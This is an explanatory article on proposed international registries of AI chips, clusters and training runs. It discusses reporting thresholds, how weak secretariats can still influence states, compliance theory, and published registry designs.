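# International AI compute registries and secretariats with limited powers

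## What are a compute registry and a secretariat with limited powers?

A compute registry is a standing record of large holdings of AI chips, or of very large AI training jobs, and who is responsible for each. A secretariat is the permanent staff that serves an international agreement or organisation. A secretariat with limited powers may collect reports, ask questions about them, compare and publish them, and give advice, but its decisions do not bind member states. For example, it might keep a list of the world's largest AI computing facilities but be unable to punish a government that leaves something off.

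As of early December 2026, no international compute registry is in operation. There are only a handful of national rules and several proposals. *OHGOOD: A Coordination Body for Compute Governance* proposes a non-profit register of AI chips and their owners. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that would have states locate existing AI chips.

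Much of the interest in a compute registry comes from a worry that countries will guess wrongly about each other's AI computing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Cold War "missile gap", when wrong estimates of Soviet missile strength created pressure in the United States for a bigger missile programme. Large, unexplained investments in AI computing could create similar suspicion. The paper adds that more openness could make a race worse in some cases.

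### Compute, and why people can count it

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model by having it learn from large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but there are so many answers that inference uses most of the total. Sastry and colleagues cite company estimates that inference accounts for 60 to 90 per cent, though those figures are several years old.

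Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. An AI chip is a processor specialised for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100, and a cluster is many AI chips connected by fast links so that they can work on one job. A cluster rated at 10²⁰ FLOP per second would, at full speed, complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. In practice it would take longer, because clusters do not reach their rated speed.

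Both numbers come from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to notify the US government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. Each figure is a threshold, the amount of compute above which someone has to report.

Thresholds can also be set in other units. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters story, describes a draft US rule that attaches different export conditions to installations of 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers* describes another planned US rule, with a threshold of 12 million units of an official performance measure, or roughly 750 H100s. Counting chips is simpler, but newer chips will do more work, so a threshold in units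 of performance goes out of date more slowly.

Compute is one of three technical ingredients of AI, along with data and algorithms, and it is by far the easiest to count. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm almost for free, and nobody can recall it after publication. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects with specifications, two users cannot fully use the same chip at the same time, and a large number of chips is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. Facilities on this scale can cover several football fields, and their builders need permits and a power supply.

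The sales records of a few companies would cover most of what a registry needs to know about new chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics chips, the main kind of AI chip, was above 90 per cent in the sources that Sastry and colleagues used. The Tech Portal's *US could mandate government approval for global AI chip sales by Nvidia* (2026) puts it at 80 per cent or more.

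This argument has limits. Most large data centres hold ordinary computers, so a satellite picture of a big building is weak evidence of AI work. A determined government could also put its chips underground. Some specialised models may be dangerous despite needing little compute, and these would fall below any sensible threshold. Although compute is easy to count, the OECD's 2023 report *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* found that no country had sufficient data on its own AI compute.

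### Three different records

People use the word "registry" for at least three things.

A chip registry lists which chips and clusters exist, where they are and who owns them. In the version that Sastry and colleagues sketch, chip producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a ledger, and auditors search the ledger for chips that are unaccounted for. Manufacturers might give each chip a unique identifier, although how to do this cheaply without damaging the chip is an open question. Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so the owner and the user are different firms, and even with a perfect chip registry governments might not know who had trained which models.

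A training-run registry records individual runs. The developer, or the cloud company that rents out the chips, files a notice when a run is going to pass the threshold. Cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour, so their billing records can be compared with the developer's notice. Comparing records this way, without entering the site, is called cross-checking.

The third is a safety-practice registry, which holds reports on what tests a developer ran on a model, what the tests found, and how the developer protects the model from theft. Outside evidence is scarcest for this type of registry. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent.

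Executive Order 14110 contained all three duties (to report clusters, training runs and safety test results), which may be one reason people discuss them as if they were one. Separating them is useful because a government might accept one and refuse another. A country's rivals can partly work out for themselves where its clusters are, but they may learn from test results what a new model can do.

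All three also miss whatever nobody reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses of compute from showing that there are no undeclared ones. It focuses on large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips for several months. Verification, which means establishing whether a report is true or whether a party has kept a rule, requires both tasks, but a registry on its own contains only declarations.

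A compute registry also restricts nothing. *Report: Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a proposal for registration in the United States, counts this as an advantage because registration would not slow innovation by itself. It adds that registration would make later limits more feasible, which could worry a government that opposes such limits.

### How much an international body may do

International bodies differ enormously in what their members allow them to do. The table runs from the least power to the most.

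| Power | What the body may do | Example | Limited powers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositary | Keep the treaty text and record which states have joined | The UN Secretary-General, for many treaties | Yes |
| Reporting office | Receive reports, ask about gaps, compare and publish | The World Health Organization, for reports of epidemics | Yes |
| Peer review | Organise reviews in which members assess one another | The Financial Action Task Force, on money laundering | Yes |
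| Inspection | Send its own staff into sites | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | No |
| Binding decisions | Issue rulings that members must follow | The UN Security Council; trade disputes at the World Trade Organization | No |

The line between secretariats with limited powers and stronger bodies falls between peer review and inspection. The IAEA is hard to place because it inspects states but cannot compel them to do anything. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* treats this limit as deliberate, since the agency verifies and reports while national authorities regulate their own nuclear industries. Even the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, depends on the state's consent. If the agency finds a breach, its board may report it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, an arrangement that *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would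 copy for AI. Only the Security Council could issue a binding order.

The IAEA's inspectors can see for themselves, while a reporting office has to rely on what governments choose to send it and whatever outside evidence it can find. This difference in what the two can know is large enough to place inspection beyond limited powers, even though the IAEA would count as a weak body if judged only by its power to make binding decisions. "An IAEA for AI", a popular phrase since 2023, therefore describes something stronger than a registry with a secretariat.

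International bodies also differ in whom they monitor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contrasts an organisation that would monitor and certify jurisdictions, on the model of the International Civil Aviation Organization, with one that would monitor and might inspect projects, meaning firms and their clusters. Similarly, a registry could collect national totals from governments or reports directly from companies.

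### A weak body is not the same as a non-binding agreement

An agreement can be legally binding even if its secretariat has no power. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives the standard explanation. It divides the legal character of an international arrangement into three dimensions that can vary independently: obligation (whether states are legally bound), precision (how exactly the rules define what states must do) and delegation (whether states have given a third party authority to interpret and apply the rules, or settle disputes).

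Their examples cover most of the possible combinations. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances had binding and very exact rules but delegated no significant authority. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere was much the same. Agenda 21, the environmental programme that states adopted at Rio in 1992, was not legally binding, but UN agencies had the job of implementing it. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was not binding and delegated little. Non-binding agreements hardly ever create a body with judicial powers. Where obligation is low, states delegate administrative tasks.

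A treaty could require every member to report each computing cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second to an office by the end of January. A state that ignored the deadline would be breaking international law, but the office could only publish its name. Other members might take further action. Alternatively, governments could agree informally to send the same data to the same office. The office would have the same powers, but a state that failed to report would not be breaking international law.

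*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear system as one in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets out the commitments and the IAEA checks compliance. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman (2003) treats a formal treaty, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring as separate tools. Each gives states a stronger reason not to break an agreement, and states can use some without the others.

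*The Concept of International Delegation* points out that exact rules make an agreement more like law but may leave less authority with the body that applies them. A secretariat has nothing to interpret if the treaty sets a threshold of 10²⁰, but if the treaty refers to "large clusters", somebody has to decide what counts as large, and an office meant to be weak could gain real influence by doing so.

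### Why governments might prefer a weak body

Sovereignty is the obvious reason to limit a secretariat's powers. Governments dislike taking orders from outsiders, especially about a technology with military uses. Abbott and colleagues observe that states often settle for softer arrangements when they disagree about norms and guard their autonomy closely, because they would not accept harder ones.

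Secrecy matters at least as much. A central record of who is training what, and on how much hardware, would be valuable to spies, and Sastry and colleagues warn that even ordinary staff moves between a regulator and competing firms could leak valuable information. They are writing about regulators in general, but the problem is worse for an office whose employees come from rival countries. An office that holds only locations and totals has less to leak than one whose inspectors have been inside the buildings, though it also knows less.

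Another argument for limited powers is speed, both in reaching an agreement and in changing it. Meyer's *Soft Law As Delegation* (2008) argues that binding rules are hard to amend because every state in effect holds a veto, while under non-binding rules a state with a strong interest can adopt a better practice and let others follow. He acknowledges that this weakens the formal equality of states. Strictly, the argument supports a non-binding agreement more than a weak body, but it matters for any registry with a fixed threshold, because growth in compute can make the threshold outdated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the compute used to train notable AI models had been doubling about every six months, a rate that gives sixteenfold growth in two years. As of February 2024, no publicly known model had reached the 10²⁶ threshold.

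Uncertainty about the technology is another reason to limit the secretariat's powers. Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, partly because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same chips. A government may therefore reasonably hesitate to give an international body lasting authority over a measure that could turn out to be the wrong one.

Sometimes a registry and a secretariat with limited powers are the strongest measures available. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying America must stay ahead of China, and that the AI executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable US–China limit might not be achievable. Governments would give up less by joining a registry than by accepting a slowdown, since they could report their clusters and keep building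 them.

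## How can a body that cannot compel its members change what they do?

A body with limited powers can influence its members in six main ways. It can reduce their uncertainty about one another, give them common definitions, and prompt them to set up offices that collect data. It can also expose them to peer judgement, draft the texts they negotiate over, and enlist others who do have power. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger group theories of international regimes (the agreed rules and institutions in one policy area) by whether they stress interests, power or knowledge, and a weak body can draw on all three.

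### Reducing uncertainty about others

Governments sometimes fail to make an agreement that would benefit all of them because none can tell whether the others will keep it. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane compares this problem to the economist George Akerlof's analysis of the used-car market. Sellers know which cars are faulty but buyers do not, so buyers offer less for every car, and the owners of good cars refuse to sell. A dealer with a good reputation can make these sales possible. Keohane argues that the secretariats of international organisations can help in a similar way by giving all members unbiased information on roughly equal terms.

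Suppose that two states each choose whether to restrain their AI programmes or to race. The table gives the payoff to one of them.

| Its own choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 (or 5, in a second version) | 2 |

Let p be the probability, in this state's judgement, that the other will restrain itself. Restraint then yields 4p on average, and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is better when p is above 2/3. A state that puts p at one half expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If the other state reasons the same way, both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. But if a report the state trusts raises p to 0.8, restraint yields 3.2 and racing yields 2.8, so the state chooses restraint without anyone threatening it.

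In the second version, a state that races while the other holds back gets 5. If p is the probability that the other holds back, racing has an expected value of 2 + 3p, which is always more than the 4p from restraint. Even a state that is certain the other will hold back does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 4. No report can change the choice unless the two states will meet again and can retaliate.

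In the first version, a racing state has a reason to file a false report, because it gets 3 rather than 2 if its rival holds back. If a restraining state always reports truthfully and a racing state sometimes claims to be restraining, a reader who initially puts the probability of restraint at 1/2 will end up above 2/3 only if a racing state would lie less than half the time. A reader who starts at 1/5 needs the rate of lying to be below 1/8. Keohane points out that communication does not reduce uncertainty by itself, since some of it is deception. A report therefore needs outside evidence behind it even when both states would prefer joint restraint.

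A registry may also collect the wrong kind of information. According to Keohane, governments want to know their partners' resources, but also their intentions and whether they will keep an agreement in bad times. He thinks secretive governments are at a disadvantage because they cannot convince others that they mean what they say. A list of existing clusters covers resources and is only weak evidence of what a government plans to do next year.

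Much depends on how the body gets its information. The political scientist Dai observes that theorists made supplying information central to their account of international institutions but did little to specify how institutions do it. She contrasts the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which carries out routine and special inspections, with most human rights treaty bodies. A compute registry without inspectors would be closer to the human rights bodies.

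### Supplying common definitions

States can solve some problems without trusting each other. Commuters who want to meet at Grand Central Station in New York can meet under the clock, and any other spot would work just as well if everyone chose it. Keohane notes that in situations like this, nobody gains by hiding their intentions.

Part of a registry's work is getting governments to count compute the same way. Suppose governments must report clusters of more than 50,000 chips, and a company runs 20,000 chips at each of three linked sites. One government might count a single cluster of 60,000 and report it, while another might count three clusters and report nothing. Both would be acting honestly, but their reports would not be comparable. A secretariat could solve this by publishing a definition of a cluster with a few worked examples. Governments would have reason to follow it because a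 shared measure makes everyone else's reports more useful to them.

This stops working when a government gains from reading the definition differently. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required each country to put its early-warning radars on the periphery of its territory. The Soviet Union placed some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. Chayes and Chayes (1993) report in *On Compliance* that some people thought this silence contributed to the later decision to build a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border.

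More exact wording helps only up to a point. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere ran to two or three pages, while the later treaty on reducing strategic nuclear weapons was the size of a telephone book, but Chayes and Chayes warn that detail creates loopholes. For example, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) banned import quotas, so Nixon administration lawyers arranged for Japanese steel producers to limit their American sales "voluntarily". A secretariat that cannot issue binding interpretations can still say publicly that such an arrangement breaks the spirit of the rule, though members can disagree.

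### Making governments build the offices that produce the reports

A government that agrees to submit a report must choose a ministry to write it, pass a rule requiring companies to disclose what they own, and hire people who can tell an AI cluster from an ordinary data centre. It may be starting from very little, given the gaps the OECD found in national data.

Once the office exists, it tends to keep doing its job. Chayes and Chayes argue that government departments run on routine, so following the rule becomes normal, and an official who wants to break it has to persuade colleagues. Keohane adds that officials who work on the same problem in different countries get to know one another, discuss their governments' policies critically and sometimes see each other's documents. This gives each government a better idea of what the others are likely to do. He also notes that such contacts are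 often quite limited at the highest levels of government, where leaders would probably make decisions about an AI race.

The weak point is government reporting, which Chayes and Chayes describe as generally disappointing. They say it is widely accepted that a missing report reflects low priority at home or a lack of administrative capacity. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances was a partial exception. It could not function without accurate data, so its members and secretariat worked hard to fill the gaps, with some success. This suggests that a compute registry will get better reports if something its members value depends on the numbers. A secretariat may also have to pay for some of the reporting offices that governments lack. Neither measure helps with a government that can count its clusters but prefers to keep the total secret.

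### Reputation and peer pressure

A government that breaks a rule sets a bad precedent, but Keohane considers this a weak deterrent because the harm is spread over everybody. The government itself bears the damage to its reputation, since others will be slower to make agreements with it or will ask for better terms. His example is a GATT member whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts want protection from imports. The government might gain from a quota if it considered only nuts and bolts, but it also wants other countries to open their markets to its semiconductors, and breaking the rules would make that harder.

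Reputation can influence states only if they expect to deal with each other again, watch each other's conduct, and consider past conduct when they make new agreements. Keohane also cites the legal scholar Philip Heymann, who observed that reputation gives no incentive when an action is secret or when others cannot retaliate effectively. A hidden cluster would therefore not harm its owner's reputation until someone found it.

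Governments are also more likely to stay in an agreement when other business depends on it. Keohane argues that a self-interested government would leave a regime that stood alone as soon as some alternative was less burdensome, and that it stays because leaving would affect its other agreements. If governments treated a registry as a technical matter, separate from trade and security, they would have little of this incentive to stay.

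Peer pressure works through argument as well as through the fear of losing future deals. In what Chayes and Chayes call "jawboning", the members ask a government to explain a suspicious act, examine its reasons in public and private meetings, and reject its excuses one by one until it has to choose between complying and openly defying the rule. Chayes and Chayes give the Krasnoyarsk radar as an example. The Soviet Union first said it was for tracking objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

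It is hard to say how much of this was persuasion, because the United States had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar. The international ban on trade in ivory is ambiguous in the same way. Japan accepted it in 1989, and the head of its environment agency said he wanted "to avoid isolation in the international community". But the United States had hinted at trade sanctions, and there was open talk that the treaty's members would refuse to hold their next conference in Japan if it stayed out. It is hard to find a case in *On Compliance* of a government giving way to criticism alone.

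### Drafting and agenda-setting by staff

Governments usually negotiate over a text, and the staff of an international body often write the first version. They also arrange the meetings, propose the agenda and summarise the evidence. A delegation can change any line of the draft, but it has to notice the line and explain its objection, and small delegations may have no specialist who could do so.

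Staff can act on a problem years before governments start negotiating over it. The UN Environment Programme, which could not bind any government, called the first conference on the ozone layer in 1977, eight years before states adopted a convention on it. It also set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change with the World Meteorological Organization, and the panel started work two years before formal climate negotiations began.

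Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, in *Rules for the World*, trace this kind of influence to the authority that international bureaucracies get from their expertise and apparent neutrality. They argue that bureaucracies shape policy by classifying things, as when the UN refugee agency judges who counts as a refugee. An office that classified compute clusters as training or inference would have some of the same influence, since governments might later regulate only one group. Barnett and Finnemore also warn that bureaucracies can become attached to their own procedures and lose sight of their purpose.

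Governments can take this influence away. After negotiators had worked on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea for more than ten years, a new American administration found the result unacceptable. Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner's *Managers of Global Change*, which compares environmental secretariats and agencies, depicts the staff of the UN climate convention as having little freedom because governments with a lot to lose watched them closely. Staff have the most freedom when governments care little about the details, and governments would probably care a great deal about the details of a compute registry.

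### Working through others who have power

A body that cannot punish rule-breakers may be able to work through others who can. Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl call this "orchestration". The body finds intermediaries that share its aims, such as companies, campaign groups or other international organisations, and supports them with information, recognition or money. These intermediaries help voluntarily and influence the states or firms that the body wants to reach.

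Oil pollution from ships is a related case, although the rules there were binding. From 1954, an international treaty limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Inspectors could not watch ships on the open ocean, and discharges ran from three to over thirty times the legal limit. In 1978, the International Maritime Organization instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that oil and water would not mix. Port officials could check this easily, and they could detain a tanker without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The organisation detained no ships itself, but it had written a rule that port officials could enforce.

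This route depends on finding a powerful party willing to act. The International Whaling Commission spent years urging Japan to stop whaling, and Japan agreed to a temporary moratorium only when the United States threatened trade sanctions. Few states can make such threats, and sanctions tend to work best against weak countries, as *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) notes in summarising the case against them. A small country that left clusters off a registry might worry about losing access to chips. The United States and China would have less to fear, and their reports matter most.

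### Does high compliance mean that reporting and help are enough?

Scholars of international law have long said that most states keep most of their agreements, and critics tend to accept this. In a survey of the field, Simmons mentions that some leading realists, who explain international politics mainly by power, grant that compliance is fairly widespread. The two sides disagree about what follows from it.

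Chayes and Chayes hold that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They trace many apparent breaches to three other causes. The treaty may be ambiguous, so that two governments read it differently in good faith. A government may be unable to do what it promised. Cutting sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent, for example, requires regulating power stations and cars, which takes money and skilled officials. Finally, a treaty may ask for social and economic changes that take time. Chayes and Chayes propose better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness. They think formal penalties matter only in rare and extreme cases.

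Chayes and Chayes give several reasons to expect states to comply with treaties. States need not sign a treaty that conflicts with their interests, and governments would have little reason to spend years negotiating if they expected nobody to be bound. Reconsidering every commitment would also take up officials' time. They cite a survey by Keohane of two hundred years of American foreign relations, which found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases of inconvenient commitments that raised a serious question of whether to comply. However, they acknowledge that nobody can verify the general level of compliance, and that they assume a tendency to comply because the assumption is useful.

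Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but argue that this doesn't prove much, because states choose their treaties and may choose ones they can keep without effort. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestra. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district with no cuts, and counts few mistakes in either. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

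The difficulty of the treaty is therefore what matters. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation, and measure it by how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The deeper the cut they agree on, the more each could gain by cheating, and this gain grows faster than the gain from the agreement. A treaty to reduce tariffs by 5 per cent survives if a cheat can expect two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can support a cut of only about 37 per cent.

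The historical evidence comes largely from arms control. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced an agreement in 1972 that froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number. The second, in 1979, would have let each side's total of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Both agreements were easy to keep. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and there were serious violations. For example, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced. Japan was able to measure its ships accurately, so lack of capacity cannot explain the violation.

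Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some cases are awkward for their argument. Treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s had no enforcement provisions, yet they removed whole classes of missiles from Europe and cut strategic warheads by 40 per cent. They reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody can say what the Soviet Union would have built without the treaties. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for compliance than all dispute resolution and enforcement combined.

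Chayes and Chayes suggest another possibility, that governments partly discover their interests while they negotiate. If so, even when a treaty requires only what states already want, negotiating it may have helped to make them want it. Downs and colleagues point out that most cuts in ozone-depleting gases came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, but those cuts could have been a response to the negotiations. A forecast of what states would have done without a treaty therefore has to start before the talks, and such forecasts are hard to make.

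### What evidence would separate the two views?

A high rate of compliance fits both views, so researchers need other evidence, such as a comparison of what states did under a treaty with what they had planned before the talks. If demanding agreements succeed without penalties, that supports the view of Chayes and Chayes. Downs and colleagues would expect demanding agreements without penalties to be rare or to fail.

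Another approach is to follow one policy area as its rules become stricter. Under GATT, either party to a trade dispute could block the panel's report. When governments agreed on deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where reports take effect unless every member objects and retaliation can follow automatically. In European integration, too, courts grew stronger as commitments deepened. This is good evidence that negotiators thought enforcement mattered, but weaker evidence that cooperation would have failed without it.

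The violations may be more informative. If most come from poor states or concern vague clauses, and stop when someone provides help, then Chayes and Chayes are right about the cause. If capable states break clear rules that are expensive to follow, then Downs and colleagues are right. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution in Europe, though only one treaty, does not fit the first pattern well, because its wording is clear, its members had enough time, and greater political capacity did not lead to better compliance. The tanker rules fit both accounts, because the new standard made violations both visible and expensive.

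For a compute registry, both views predict that the first reports will have gaps. One useful test would be to offer governments staff, training and clear definitions, and see which gaps close. Gaps that remain in the reports of rich states, particularly where military clusters are likely, would support Downs and colleagues. The registry's staff could also check how much of each report was already public, since states could comply perfectly with almost no depth of cooperation if their reports only repeated companies' press releases.

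### Why states choose hard or soft law

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000) ask why states make some agreements stricter than others. They define hard law as strong on obligation, precision and delegation, the three dimensions from *The Concept of Legalization*, and soft law as weaker on at least one. On their scale, a body that gathers substantial information, monitors conduct and offers non-binding arbitration has a moderate level of delegation, above a purely consultative forum. A compute registry with an active secretariat would also rank as moderate.

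In their account, hard law requires states to negotiate at length and give up some autonomy at the start, but it makes their promises more believable. This matters most when cooperation would bring large benefits but each party could gain a lot by cheating, especially if cheating is hard to detect. Soft law suits states that want to move quickly or are unsure about the problem, and it makes compromise easier between states with different interests and unequal power.

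In the example of the two states, soft law may be enough if the payoff for racing while the other state holds back is 3, because each state needs only to be confident that the other will hold back. If the payoff is 5, each state needs a commitment that makes racing less attractive. Yet a payoff of 5 is most likely where AI has great military value, and governments are least willing to give up control there, so they may end up with soft law where the argument for hard law is strongest.

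This also makes it hard to judge soft law by its results. A soft agreement may fail because it was soft, or because its signatories disagreed too much to accept anything stronger. Anyone who compares the records of weak and strong bodies faces the same problem as the school board member, since states chose which kind to create.

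## What would an international compute registry record, and who would report to it?

Researchers have published several designs for a compute registry since 2023. Most would leave out ordinary computers and small owners. The designs differ on whether to record chips, clusters or training runs, how large these must be to be included, and whether companies or governments should report them.

### The main designs

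The idea of a directory that records who owns each advanced AI chip goes back at least to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla* (2023). That same year, Mauricio Baker suggested that states account for their chips as they do for nuclear material. Sastry and colleagues drew on both in 2024 when they described a ledger of chip transfers.

Behrens, Janků and colleagues (2024), then at the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, proposed a Global Compute Registry of clusters in *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*. The G7 countries would help found it, and any country could join. The proposal cites Executive Order 14110, since revoked, as a precedent.

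Later designs are more detailed. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes tracking each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes one registry for chip makers' output and another for the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a record of what data centres use their chips for. The most precise design is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.

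| Design | What it lists | Who reports | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | AI chips bound for supercomputers | Chip producers, sellers and resellers | Each transfer, with an identifier for the chip |
| Behrens and colleagues | Large clusters | Owners | Location, capacity, changes of owner, who uses the cluster and for what |
| Belfield | The most advanced AI chips | At least six companies | Ownership and transfers, from manufacture to destruction |
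| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Chip makers' output, and individual chips | Chip makers, then whoever holds the chips | Volumes, specifications and sales; serial number, past owners, transfers and declared use |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Computing jobs | Data-centre operators | Training or inference, model, project and size |
| The MIRI draft | Clusters with more capacity than 16 H100s | Governments | Location, chip type, quantity, serial numbers and the links between chips |

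The MIRI draft requires so much reporting because it would have to enforce a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and its technical body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips. A secretariat with limited powers could use the same form without the ban or the approvals.

### Chips, clusters or training runs

A register of chips gives the most exact picture but takes the most work to maintain, because factories make millions of AI chips a year and the chips are easy to move. The task is more manageable if the register covers only the most advanced chips, which Belfield puts at less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

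Someone has to decide which chips the registry covers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes giving this job to a working group of technical agencies and chip-producing countries, which would use standard performance tests. Any threshold would give companies a reason to design chips that fall just below it. Nvidia similarly made the H800 to fit within American limits on exports to China.

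A register of clusters has far fewer entries, and it avoids some of this trouble because it can record the total performance of whatever chips are there. Under the MIRI draft, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Three linked sites with 20,000 chips each would count as one cluster of 60,000. But a cluster register misses chips that people buy a few at a time and keep in separate places. Under the draft, governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone gathers such chips into a new cluster.

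Training runs are closest to what worries people, but also the easiest to misreport. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that an operator could probably falsify a simple log of computing jobs, for example by splitting one large job into several small ones. US tax law requires a business to report cash receipts above $10,000 even if they arrive in two or more related transactions, and a registry would need the same kind of rule for related computing jobs.

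More detail would make the log harder to falsify. The MIRI draft would have governments report every run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, hand over all the training code, and give access to all the data. Few governments would share this much with a body they did not trust with any powers. A weak secretariat would probably do best to start by recording clusters, because outsiders can see many of them and a list of clusters reveals less about how anyone trains a model.

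### How many chips does a large run need?

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 35 per cent of their peak, one chip performs about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 3.3 million chip-days.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
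| 10²⁴ | 33,000 | 330 |
| 10²⁵ | 330,000 | 3,300 |
| 10²⁶ | 3.3 million | 33,000 |

Under Executive Order 14110, a company could have used a cluster too small to report for a training run large enough to report. A cluster of 33,000 such chips has a combined peak of 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, only a third of the 10²⁰ at which its owner had to report it. To list every cluster capable of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days, a registry would need a threshold of about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or half that to allow for runs of 200 days.

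The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The MIRI draft calculates that sixteen H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, while the method above gives about 21 days. The draft assumes that chips run at half their peak speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A developer could choose assumptions that kept its estimate just under a threshold. The registry should therefore ask for the type of chip, the number of chips and the days they ran, so that the secretariat can calculate the total itself. It also needs a rule about number formats, such as the one in the MIRI draft, which counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

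A lower threshold covers more data centres but is harder to check. According to the MIRI draft, data centres with 100,000 H100s are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. It is unclear whether those with 1,000 are easy to find, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The draft still sets its threshold at 16 chips because it aims to prevent secret training, and 16 chips would take two years to reach its 10²⁴ limit even under its optimistic assumptions.

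A secretariat without inspectors would learn little from a list of 100-chip clusters, since nobody could tell whether the list was complete. A reporting threshold of around 10,000 H100s would be closer to what outsiders can check. But a cluster just under this size could still complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in little more than a month.

### Who should file the reports?

It makes sense to start with chip makers because there are so few of them. Belfield thinks a registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These companies already track their products and purchases closely, so reporting would take little extra work. If they agreed, a non-profit could run such a registry without a treaty.

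However, all six are American or Taiwanese, and China has a growing chip industry of its own. China would get a good picture of American compute from a registry built on their reports, but the United States would learn little about chips made in China. Belfield expects that the United States and its allies would start such a system without China. This would help prevent smuggling but do little to reduce uncertainty between the two main rivals.

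A registry that collects its reports through states would have trouble covering Taiwan, which is home to TSMC but cannot join most international agreements. The MIRI draft cites a precedent in nuclear policy, where Taiwan accepts international inspections through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. A registry could receive Taiwanese data under a similar arrangement.

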